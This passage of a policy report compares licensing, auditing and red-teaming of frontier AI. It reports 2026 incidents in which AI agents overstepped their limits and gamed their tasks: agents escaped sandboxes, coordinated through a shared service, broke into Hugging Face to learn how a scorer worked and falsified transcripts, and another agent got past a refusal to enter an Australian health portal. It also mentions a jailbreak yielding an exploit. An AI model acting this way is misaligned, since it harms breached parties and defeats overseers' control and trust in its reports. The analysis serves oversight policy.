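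Licensing is harder to apply to foreign models. An American authority could refuse a licence to a foreign company selling its model in the United States, but it could not stop people from downloading open weights published elsewhere. If a foreign developer were going to publish an equally dangerous model in three months, stopping the American one would delay the danger by only that long. The delay could be valuable if software companies used it to repair weaknesses, but less so if nobody prepared. A licensing law might also lead American developers to move some work abroad. These are good reasons to seek agreement between the main AI-producing countries, though Ball sees no present path to global governance. A national licence would still have some use without such an agreement, because the most capable models come from few companies and their lead gives defenders time.

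A government could also abuse the power to license, for example by delaying a company that had criticised the president or approving one that had supported him. Sexton accepts that future administrations could use authority over releases for purposes other than safety. He answers that the White House can already stop a model through export controls and other orders, without publishing a standard or treating similar models alike. A statute could require both. This is a good argument for putting the power into law, provided the law also takes the decision away from the president. A licensing law that let officials refuse for any reason would make the present problem worse, since the government could then stop a model simply by not answering an application.

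### What drugs and aircraft show

The United States strengthened its drug law after a medicine sold in 1937 killed more than 100 people. S.E. Massengill had sold the liquid, a treatment for throat infections, after its laboratory checked only the flavour, appearance and smell. Nobody tested whether it was poisonous until doctors reported deaths, and the solvent turned out to be a toxic chemical used in antifreeze. A 1938 law allowed the FDA to inspect factories, seize products and demand evidence of safety before sale.

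Drug approval is a useful but limited comparison for AI licensing. A drug trial measures the effect of one fixed substance on patients with a particular condition. People use a general-purpose model for thousands of purposes, some attackers will look for harmful ones, and the developer may change the model a week after approval. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, which a drug can't do. An AI authority could require evidence from developers, as the FDA does from drug manufacturers, but it would need a different method of testing.

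*Certified Safe* bases its plan mainly on US certification of aircraft designs, which it describes as remarkably successful. A developer would need permission from an authority to start any very large training run, and would have to submit a timetable, forecasts of the model's abilities and proof of adequate security. During training, the authority and the developer would agree on the requirements and experiments for release. After the experiments, a developer that met the requirements would receive a document setting out where and how it could deploy the model and what it had to monitor.

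*Certified Safe* cites a record of only two deaths in American commercial aviation between 2010 and 2024. That record reflects pilot training, air traffic control and maintenance as well as certification, and it ended in January 2025, when a collision near Washington killed 67 people. It also excludes the worst recent failure of aircraft certification, the Boeing 737 MAX, because the plane's two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, happened abroad. They killed 346 people after flight-control software that relied on a single sensor repeatedly pushed the planes' noses down. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the design after leaving much of the detailed work to Boeing employees. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the software.

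A regulator with decades of experience licensed the 737 MAX. An AI authority would have much less experience and might depend even more on the developer's account of its own product. The 737 MAX crashes and the history of drug approval suggest five things an AI authority would need.

Licensing requires standards set in advance, so that applicants know what they must show. Without them, applicants cannot plan their tests, and officials can change the requirements to suit a particular applicant.

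A licensing authority needs enough experts and computing power to repeat important tests itself. Sexton puts CAISI's budget at $15 million and proposes at least $100 million a year. Ball doubts that Congress would keep paying. He gives the example of the Commerce Department bureau that enforces export controls on AI chips, which both parties support but which he says still lacks money and modern computers.

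Inspectors should be able to enter a developer's premises, demand records and talk to engineers without their managers present. *Certified Safe* also calls for better ways to detect large training runs and stronger protection for whistleblowers, since a developer might secretly use an unlicensed model internally.

**Deadlines.** The drug law of 1962 extended the FDA's time limit for reviewing a new drug from 60 to 180 days. A review that long would take up half of a model's first year, and after a year it might no longer be a frontier model. A licensing law must also specify what happens when time runs out. Automatic approval would reward a developer for overwhelming the staff with documents, while automatic refusal would let officials block a model without giving a reason. A better rule would let a court order a prompt decision and require the authority to explain the delay.

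**Appeal.** A developer refused a license needs written reasons and a quick hearing before someone independent of the officials who refused it. This protects the developer from political abuse. It can also correct officials' natural caution, because people will blame them for approving a harmful model but may never notice the benefits lost when a safe one is delayed. Outsiders should be able to challenge approvals too, or the authority will hear only from companies that want approval.

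Sexton warns that government agencies can take years to act, or even decades if their rules are too strict. He cites a sunscreen ingredient that the FDA approved in June 2026, years after people in Europe and Asia had started using it.

### Ball's alternative: certification in exchange for legal protection

Ball proposes a system that developers could choose to join. A government commission would license private regulators, which would write safety and security standards and audit each participating developer once a year. Developers that met the standards would be protected from lawsuits over harm that customers caused by misusing their models. Ball compares this protection to a telephone company's, which fraud victims can't sue for carrying the criminal's calls.

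Victims could still sue a protected developer if it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or if its own use of a model caused the harm, for example when a model escaped from a test. A private regulator could withdraw protection from a developer that broke its rules. Ball also suggests that legislators could reduce or remove the protection for very large losses, such as property damage above $500 million.

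Developers might all choose the most lenient regulator, as some banks did with credit-rating agencies before 2008. To guard against this, Ball would let the commission withdraw a negligent regulator's licence, which would immediately end protection for every developer that had relied on it. A careful company would then have a reason to avoid a careless regulator. But the commission might hesitate to impose such a large penalty. If one regulator certified three of the five largest developers, withdrawing its licence would expose all three to lawsuits because of one company's mistake.

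Ball expects competing private bodies to hire experts, adopt new technology and improve their methods faster than a government office would. That is plausible, and the scheme could start without agreement on a single national standard. Developers also would not have to wait for an official to approve every model. But victims could be left to bear the loss. If a criminal used N5 to shut down a hospital, the hospital could sue the criminal, who might be impossible to find, but it could not sue Norrland if the company was certified and had taken reasonable care.

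How many developers joined Ball's plan would depend on how much they feared lawsuits, and American courts have not yet settled how far AI companies are liable for their users' actions. A developer that thought the risk small could stay out and release whatever it liked. The plan is therefore better suited to frequent, moderate harm, for which a company might expect to pay damages, than to a rare catastrophe. It would license the inspectors and let developers decide whether to release a model.

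## Government approval of models in practice

No American law requires a licence to release an AI model. In June 2026, however, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed one to let foreigners use two of its models, and two weeks later OpenAI held back a model because the White House asked it to. China has required something close to a licence since 2023. The EU lets developers release models first, but can intervene afterwards.

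### The June executive order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in operating systems and web browsers. The administration was already considering pre-release checks on such models. An early draft of the resulting order would have made the checks compulsory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. A later draft, which President Trump declined to sign in May, would have given the government 90 days of access to each model.

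Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), signed on 2 June, sets up a voluntary process. Several agencies develop classified tests of what a model can do in cyberattacks, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask for that decision while a model is still in development. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and can choose those partners together with officials.

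The 30 days therefore end when selected partners get the model, which may be some time before the public does. The order gives those partners early access so they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

Section 3(c) of the order states that nothing in that section authorises a compulsory licence, preclearance or permit for new AI models. Another clause states that the order creates no rights enforceable in court. A developer that disagrees with the NSA's decision therefore can't use the order to challenge it.

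In *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Congressional Research Service, which advises American legislators, pointed out that the order doesn't define a covered frontier model and provides no new money. It also warned that dangerous models could escape review if developers declined to take part, the criteria were too narrow or the review time was too short. The criteria are narrow in that they measure only cyber capability, so a model could be very helpful to someone making a biological weapon and still fall outside the scheme.

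The law firm Ropes & Gray noted that when the criteria are classified, a developer may not know in advance whether its model qualifies. The public also can't comment on the criteria, though it normally can on a federal standard. The firm expected that if most large developers joined a voluntary scheme, they could come to feel obliged to follow it.

### The export order against Anthropic

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used a different power. On 12 June, it sent Anthropic a letter barring foreign nationals from using the company's models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, wherever they lived and even if they worked for Anthropic. Fable 5 was the public version, released earlier that month with strong safeguards. Mythos 5 was the same model without some of those safeguards, intended for selected cybersecurity teams. Within hours, Anthropic switched off both models for everyone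 because it could not reliably sort its users by nationality (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

Commerce imposed the restriction through an "is informed" letter. Under American export rules, it can privately inform a company that it needs a licence to export something. The requirement takes effect at once, without the public consultation a general rule would need. Commerce had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but Rozenshtein describes this as the first time the government had enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

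It is doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as receiving an export. American rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. Handing over a model's weights would probably qualify, but an ordinary user only exchanges text with the model and never sees the weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the Commerce Department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release.

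Commerce could reply that access lets a foreign company copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means asking the model a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Harvard Law Review finds this unconvincing because the same rules exempt compiled software from this definition of an export, even though a determined engineer can work backwards from it to the original code.

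Rozenshtein suggests a better argument for the government. Export law covers information needed to develop or use controlled items, including some tools for cyberattacks, so a dangerous answer from the model might count as controlled technology. However, the letter restricted the models as a whole rather than particular kinds of answer. It also applied to every foreign national, although the rule it relied on concerns military intelligence users in certain countries, such as Russia and China. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which it would have had little reason to do if existing law already covered this.

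Just Security, a legal publication, argued that the courts would immediately obstruct any attempt to create a permit system without plausible statutory backing. The Commerce Department claimed that the Export Control Reform Act gave it that backing, and its order stayed in force for 18 days. The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, but Commerce withdrew the order a week later.

### What the government said was dangerous

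Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that the company had received only verbal evidence. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, gave the public explanation. According to Rozenshtein's summary, Sacks said that a partner trusted by both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a jailbreak of Fable 5 that could help produce a working cyber weapon. He said officials imposed the controls only after Anthropic refused their request to fix the weakness or withdraw the model.

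The partner was reportedly Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. Anthropic first said that the technique amounted to asking the model to read some software and fix its flaws, and that a demonstration had found a few minor flaws that were already known. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, in one case Amazon's researchers also got the model to supply an exploit, which is a way of using a flaw to attack a system. Supplying an exploit is more serious than finding a flaw, but that alone doesn't show how dangerous the result was.

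Anthropic said it had checked the report and found that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same things. If so, removing Fable 5 did little to protect anyone, since an attacker could switch to GPT-5.5. Anthropic had a strong commercial reason to reach this conclusion, but the government did not publish evidence against it, and Rozenshtein cites reports that officials had no plans to restrict comparable models. The administration was also in a dispute with Anthropic over military uses of its models, and the defence secretary publicly celebrated the order. It is therefore reasonable to suspect political retaliation, though Amazon's report did give officials a technical finding to act on.

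Anthropic also objected to the implied standard, arguing that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, every frontier developer would have to stop releasing models. UK AISI's results support this argument, since its testers had jailbroken every system they examined up to late 2025. A government could reasonably demand better protection for a more capable model, but it would have to specify how much better, and Commerce had not done so.

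### How Anthropic got its models back

The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions in two stages. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic could give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). Fable 5 remained unavailable even though it had more safeguards than Mythos 5, which suggests that officials were worried about how many people could use it. It was unclear what Anthropic had done to satisfy them.

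Lutnick wrote again on 30 June to say that neither model needed an export licence any longer, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Bove (2026) reported in Fortune that Lutnick publicly explained the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. He did not specify a test for this that another company could prepare for.

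The main technical change was a new classifier, a small AI system that spots and blocks certain requests. When it blocks a request, an older model answers instead. Anthropic said that it had worked closely with the government while training the classifier, and that the classifier stops the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time. That figure doesn't measure how well the classifier resists an attacker who looks for a different technique.

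### The delay to GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month before its planned launch. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the company thought it might have to stagger the release, but had not expected the government to approve each customer and limit the launch to around 20 partners. According to Quartz (2026), the White House's cybersecurity and science policy offices asked for the restrictions and wanted to test the security of new models before wider release.

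OpenAI began the limited preview on 26 June. It said in its public announcement that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government, but Sam Altman wrote in a memo to staff that the government was approving access "customer by customer". If officials could reject a customer, they had a veto and were not just being notified.

OpenAI said it did not want this arrangement to become the long-term default. On 8 July, 12 days after the preview began, Axios reported that the administration had given the "green light" for a broad launch.

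OpenAI may not have chosen the first users of its next model either. In mid-July, the CNBC report *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) quoted two anonymous sources who said the administration had begun to decide which companies could use the newest models. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made those decisions. A White House official told CNBC that the White House does not provide approvals for private companies' releases.

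### A framework that outsiders can't read

The June order gave agencies 60 days to write the voluntary framework. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that on 3 August a White House official said the agencies had met the deadline, but would not say what the framework contained or when companies would start using it. Officials went through it with selected companies the next day. They planned to give details only to companies that took part, according to three people quoted in Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

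The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders didn't know about it, including which models it covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The White House had recently asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from UK AISI, but reportedly then dropped the request.

OpenAI released two later models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, in the autumn. Because the criteria are classified and the framework is unpublished, outsiders can't check whether the NSA designated either as a covered model, how long the government tested it or whether OpenAI waited for consent.

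Two later steps changed the administration's organisation more than developers' duties. One created the Super Intelligence Force, the task force now working with companies on the White House Accord. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The other was an order that made "super intelligence" the official term for AI. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) notes that the order imposes no obligations on private companies but starts work on a new legal definition that Congress could adopt.

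### Does this count as licensing?

Under a licence, the developer must wait if the authority does nothing. The American measures differ on this point.

| Question | Export order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Request to limit GPT-5.6 | Framework under the June order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | Commerce Department | White House offices | NSA director decides which models are covered |
| By what standard? | None published | None published | Classified |
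| By what deadline? | None | None | Access lasts up to 30 days |
| With what reasons? | No specifics in the letter; later public statements | A wish to test security first | Not public |
| Is there an appeal? | Limited challenge in court | No formal decision to appeal against | The order creates no enforceable rights |
| What if the authority does nothing? | The ban on foreign users continues | The developer may lawfully launch | On the order's public terms, the developer may go ahead |

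The export order did require a licence, but it covered only two models from one company and came after their release. Appealing it would have been difficult because the export control statute exempts Commerce from most of the ordinary rules on court review of agency decisions. A company can still argue that an order breaches the Constitution or goes beyond the statute.

GPT-5.6 is the clearest case of de facto licensing, since no statute required OpenAI to wait. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI called its restriction voluntary, unlike Anthropic's. It was legally voluntary, but OpenAI had just seen the government force a rival to switch off its best models.

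The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the order against Anthropic implicitly threatens every developer. The timing only partly supports this. According to a source quoted in Axios's *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), OpenAI had been working with officials on the launch since before that order. But the eventual limits were stricter than OpenAI had expected, and Altman announced them as "bad news", so the threat may have affected how much OpenAI accepted.

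Under the public terms of the June order, the framework is closer to notification with a waiting period, and developers may not have to notify the government at all. The label "de facto licensing" fits what happened in June and July 2026. Whether it still fits depends on what developers do when officials ask for more time, and we know too little about the later releases to say.

Critics from different political camps have objected to how the system works. On the day the GPT-5.6 preview began, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) complained that nobody, including the administration, knew the requirements for getting "licensed". Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result an "arbitrary, post-hoc system". A developer that doesn't know the requirements can't know what to fix, and may try to please officials instead.

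The Center for American Progress worries more about abuse. It says that with secret rules, a president could give one political party early access to a powerful model before an election, or delay one company while its competitor went ahead. It doesn't claim that either has happened, and it accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to let the executive restrict models temporarily, subject to public disclosure and court review.

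The critics cited here accept some government power over releases. Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe models if a statute sets out a fair and transparent process based on technical facts. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by Americans for Responsible Innovation, also calls for a clearly defined procedure for stopping a dangerous model.

### China's filing system

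China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect on 15 August 2023 and apply to companies offering such services to the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes general chatbots, the company must complete a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. In practice this filing is close to a licence, because officials examine the application and may test the service, and a company that launches without acceptance risks an order to stop.

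The regulator had accepted 302 services by the end of 2024 and 346 by the end of March 2025, and has accepted more since. Developers whose products merely use an already accepted model can follow a simpler local registration procedure. The rules don't cover models that a company uses only internally.

The assessment mostly concerns the service's output. A technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee issued in February 2024 listed 31 risks, including political content, discrimination, intellectual property infringement and inaccurate answers in sensitive fields. A company needed a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and had to test its model on at least 1,000 of them, with at least 90 per cent of the answers acceptable. It also had to show that the model refused at least 95 per cent of the questions it was supposed to refuse and no more than 5 per cent of those it was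 supposed to answer. A national standard on the same subject followed in 2025.

The company could read these numbers before applying, so it knew more about what to prepare than Anthropic or OpenAI did in June. But the numbers are better suited to controlling everyday content than to preventing a catastrophe. A service could give 100 unacceptable answers to 1,000 questions and still pass. The 2024 document advised developers to pay attention to models that might deceive people, copy themselves or help make biological weapons, but the 31 listed risks did not include these dangers. A company could therefore meet the standard and wait for approval without its model being tested for them.

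### The EU's power to intervene

Under the AI Act, a developer can release a general-purpose model in the EU without asking permission. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the computation threshold for systemic risk, or of learning that it will.

Under enforcement powers in force since 2 August 2026, the Commission can demand documents and, if these don't settle whether the developer is complying, evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, especially after a warning from its scientific advisory panel. The developer may have to give access to the model through an API or to its source code. If the Commission finds a serious and substantiated risk, it can require the developer to reduce that risk. It can also restrict the model's sale, or withdraw or recall the model.

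Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with turnover of €20 billion could therefore owe up to €600 million, whereas American state laws set penalties of a few million dollars at most. The developer can respond before the Commission imposes a fine and can challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice.

We know of no case in which the Commission has restricted a model or fined its developer under these powers. The powers are only four months old, and an investigation could easily take longer. The threat of an investigation may already influence what developers tell the Commission, but outsiders can't measure this yet. The European procedure gives a developer more protection than the letter to Anthropic did, but it is slower. Commerce took Fable 5 offline within hours, and the Commission is very unlikely to gather documents, evaluate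 a model and hear the developer in anything like that time.

### What approval has caught so far

The Fable 5 case is weak evidence for requiring approval before release. Anthropic says that the US government, UK AISI and others together spent thousands of hours attacking the model's safeguards in the weeks before launch, and that none found a universal jailbreak. If the model had needed a licence to launch, the government would probably have granted one based on those tests. The information that led to the order came from Amazon's researchers.

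The case is better evidence for a power to act after release, because a specific finding led to a repair. But we can't tell how much the repair reduced the danger, since the two sides disagreed about whether the jailbreak gave attackers anything new. All Fable 5 users lost access for 18 days, including people using it to defend their own systems. Rozenshtein points out that a ban on foreign employees could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

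Officials had about a month of previews of GPT-5.6, then another 12 days before the broad launch. OpenAI continued testing during the limited preview, but neither the company nor officials have publicly identified a danger that the delay uncovered. Outsiders can't tell whether the model was safe enough, the review missed something, or a problem was quietly fixed.

Both American interventions focused on customers using a model for cyberattacks, not on what a model might do on its own initiative. Less than a month after Commerce cleared Mythos 5, the model took most of the unauthorised actions in UK AISI's July incident. The developer's filters were off at the time, but a new classifier for customers' requests was not designed to prevent such behaviour.

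To judge whether government approval works, outsiders would need to estimate how often officials stop a safe model or approve a dangerous one. That would require knowing how many models officials reviewed, which ones they held back, what they found and what the developers changed. Officials could publish most of this a few months after each release without helping an attacker.

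## The same incidents put to all three tools

The government approvals of mid-2026 concerned models being prepared for release to customers. In the same weeks, models that OpenAI was still training or testing broke into the systems of a company and a government agency. Those two incidents, a rewritten safety policy and a shelved release show how much red-teaming, auditing and licensing can catch. The facts come from published accounts, but the judgements about what each tool could have done are our own, and every one is open to a serious objection.

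### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, using a set of tasks called ExploitGym. It ran tens of thousands of AI agents with the usual safeguards off, each in a sandbox, a sealed environment with no direct internet access. The agents could get software packages from an internal service, Artifactory. According to OpenAI's technical report, they used flaws in this service to reach the internet, where they found login tokens belonging to Hugging Face users. Between 11 and 13 July they used those tokens, and flaws in Hugging Face's software, to run commands on its servers and copy four private code repositories.

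Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer worried about its own data, and discovered only on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. It said so publicly a day later. Yet staff had seen warning signs for weeks:

- Around 26 May an internal team noticed an agent using Artifactory as a message board, as well as cases of forbidden internet access.
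- On 27 June a security alarm led responders to an ExploitGym test whose agents were using Artifactory in the same way. On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop.
- On 5 July, after Artifactory had crashed, responders found that an intruder had gained administrator's control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service, and cyber tests resumed on 7 July.

Agents were back on the internet early on 8 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several warning signs. OpenAI concedes that some of them could have triggered an earlier response.

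### What the outside investigators could see

OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research investigate how the agents had behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their access in unusual detail. The researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices, spoke to nine of its researchers and received transcripts from about 1,300 agents, including the models' raw reasoning, plus more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged. They took no fee but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

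The investigators could not query the main model or search OpenAI's systems themselves. OpenAI could redact anything non-public, but they state that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. The original plan was for two days. They had about 285 transcripts at first, and most of the rest arrived on their third visit, after they had pointed out gaps.

About 1,200 agents had used the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95 per cent of those involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the others on GPT-5.6 Sol.

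Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they believed it would reject answers obtained by cheating. The scorer made no such check. The agents had worked out how to generate the answers within hours, so better protection for answer keys would not have removed their main reason for breaking in. This finding corrects the usual explanation that the agents were after the answers. A letter to OpenAI from several state attorneys general, which the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) signed on 4 August, described the break-in as an attempt to steal an answer key, and OpenAI's own report describes agents looking for solutions.

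Some of the evidence was unreliable because agents had falsified parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts, mostly as small experiments. The investigators had far too much text to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to analyse it. They could not rule out that it had misled them.

The scope was a bigger limitation than the redactions. OpenAI set the dates, from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the agents' behaviour in May and their later attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure. The seven agreed questions left out whether safeguards had worked and whether the planned repairs would work. Fortune (2026) reported that agents had also used a German wiki as a message board, an episode OpenAI apparently chose not to disclose. Reuters' *Open AI's rogue agents used more sites than known* (2026) reported more than ten previously undisclosed websites, citing six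 independent investigations. Senator Blumenthal (2026) wrote to Sam Altman that he was troubled by reports that OpenAI had restricted independent auditing.

Wijk and colleagues think the inquiry set an excellent precedent. They also admit that, while drafting, they worried about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future. They say this worry influenced some of their decisions, but they stand by their findings. Brundage and colleagues described this pressure on auditors, and here it arose even though no fee was paid. We think the evidence was as deep as AAL-2 requires but covered too little of the company to earn that rating.

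### Why a release licence would have come too late

A red team could have attacked the sandbox instead of the model inside it. In the spring, the team would probably have noticed that many agents shared one Artifactory login, which let them leave messages for one another without exploiting any flaw. OpenAI's security staff could then have removed the shared login in April instead of July. But after OpenAI removed it, the agents escaped again by using flaws in Artifactory that nobody had known about, so a red team might have delayed the attack without preventing it.

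Testing the product would have helped even less. OpenAI later found that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that customers get. A good result on the product would therefore have been weak evidence of how the same model behaves in a research environment.

An auditor could have asked who had to stop a dangerous test, and on what evidence. In June this depended largely on the judgement of whoever was on call. OpenAI has since promised to define which kinds of misbehaviour staff must escalate and who may halt a run, which suggests that those rules were missing or unclear. An auditor could have reported that gap to the board without foreseeing the attack, and the board could have ordered a fix.

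The objection is that an annual audit would probably have missed the 46 days between the sighting of 26 May and the start of the intrusion on 11 July. An audit with four weeks of fieldwork, starting on a random date, had only about a 20 per cent chance of overlapping with that period at all. An embedded evaluator would have been there throughout, but so were OpenAI's staff, and the company's security leaders did not grasp what the messages meant.

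An audit could still answer some open questions. A letter from the office of U.S. Rep. Casar lists facts that OpenAI had not disclosed, including the danger level it had assigned to the models under its safety framework and whether the required safeguards were in place before the test.

Requiring a licence to release models would have been irrelevant, because OpenAI had no plans to release the model that did most of the damage. On 8 July, when the White House's reported "green light" for GPT-5.6 became public, the agents were setting up the message board from which GPT-5.6 Sol agents later joined the attack. Officials had been deciding who could use the product, but OpenAI needed no outside approval for what it did with the model internally.

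A licence for internal use could have made secure containment a condition and required OpenAI to report the compromise it found on 5 July. The authority could then have kept the tests suspended until someone had checked the repairs. But if every test without safeguards needed a permit, developers might run fewer of them, and everyone would know less about the risks. An authority could reduce this problem by licensing the test facility once and inspecting it, as American regulators do for laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens. The authority would still rely on the developer to report any failure between inspections.

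### The Medicare portal and the long wait for news

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an unreleased OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal run by the agency responsible for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal* reported that OpenAI was training models to answer questions about Australian health data, and that the agent found a way around the portal after the portal denied a request. The agent read non-public files and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records.

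Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delays from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, during a retrospective review of what the company called billions of agent runs. OpenAI told Australia at least 29 days later, on 10 September, by sending a message to an inbox for public tip-offs, where nobody noticed it for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after OpenAI sent the message.

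OpenAI failed to detect the incident for 54 days, then knew about it but failed to disclose it for another 29. Better monitoring would have shortened only the first delay. A reporting deadline would have shortened the second, but it would not have helped with the first because a company cannot report something it hasn't noticed.

We think a red team could have exposed the behaviour before the agent had access to real websites. The team could have built an imitation government portal that refused the agent's request, then watched what the agent did next. OpenAI could then have retrained the model or blocked its internet access. However, the behaviour may be very rare. If an agent breaks in once in a million runs, 3,000 simulated runs have only about a 0.3 per cent chance of showing it. Staging refusals should improve the odds, because agents that get what they ask for have no reason to break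 in, but nobody outside OpenAI knows the true rate.

An auditor who read OpenAI's incident records after 12 August could have asked why the company had not told the Australian government. Before then, she would probably have found nothing, because she would have relied on the same logs that OpenAI had not yet reviewed. She would also have needed a rule to hold the company to, and according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*, disclosure of such incidents is entirely up to the companies. If her contract required confidentiality, she could have told OpenAI's board about the delay, but perhaps not the Australian agency.

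An American licensing authority could have made prompt reporting a condition of training. If it had set New York's 72-hour limit, counted from 12 August, Australia would have heard by 15 August, 26 days sooner. Australia had no authority over a training run in another country. The case for a licence is weak here, though, because an ordinary reporting law could impose the same deadline without requiring permission to train a model.

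Australia has chosen that simpler remedy and also plans a regulator that can evaluate models independently. On 10 November its government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the incident, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. They include deadlines for reporting, and companies that report promptly can expect some protection from penalties. The government is also considering making it a crime to fail to prevent harm by AI. HeadTopics reported that the agent had broken no current law and that OpenAI was not expected to face consequences.

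OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament that they would welcome mandatory reporting, according to Computertrends. But a reporting deadline that starts when a company detects an incident gives it no reason to look harder, and a company that never reviewed its old runs would have nothing to report. Australia's law will need to require monitoring as well. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese also wants to know why the government's own systems missed the intrusion, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

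### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, took effect on 24 February 2026. The company had previously pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause under the new version if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies on published safety roadmaps and risk reports.

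A red team would have had nothing to attack, because the change was to a document. The team could still tell Anthropic that a safeguard had failed, but that finding would be less likely to lead to a pause than before.

An auditor checking whether Anthropic followed its own framework could have approved the company's conduct under both versions. But if Anthropic had continued to develop a model without adequate safeguards while a competitor was close behind, the auditor would have reported a broken promise before the change and compliance after it, although the risk was the same. Norrland, the invented developer, could likewise have deleted its approval rule a week before the safety board's premature decision on N5, and its auditor would have had no breach to report.

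Illinois's yearly audits will be vulnerable to this problem. No law covered so far requires a company to pause in these circumstances, so an auditor who wanted to apply an outside standard would have to fall back on good industry practice, which is a poor guide if the companies that set it are relaxing their policies. The auditor could at least list every promise the company had dropped since the last audit and ask the board to explain why.

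If Anthropic's pledge had been a condition of its licence, Anthropic would have had to apply to change it, and the licensing authority could have refused or demanded some other protection in return. However, companies would avoid making ambitious promises if they needed permission to withdraw them. It would be better for the authority to set the minimum itself and let companies change anything they had promised beyond that.

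There are also arguments for the change. If Anthropic paused alone, a less careful competitor might take the lead, and a promise the company expected to break under pressure could mislead the public more than a weaker one it meant to keep. An auditor can't settle whether the change was right, but the public could at least debate it, because Anthropic publishes its framework and journalists read the new version.

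### The shelved release of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably limited itself to what it had permission to do.

Feffer and colleagues' review of red-teaming included no case of this kind. This case suggests that internal testing can stop a release even when the company has announced no safety problem and competitors are launching their own models. It also shows how poorly one model's record predicts the next model's, since OpenAI had reported an improvement on the same point in GPT-6 Astra only weeks earlier.

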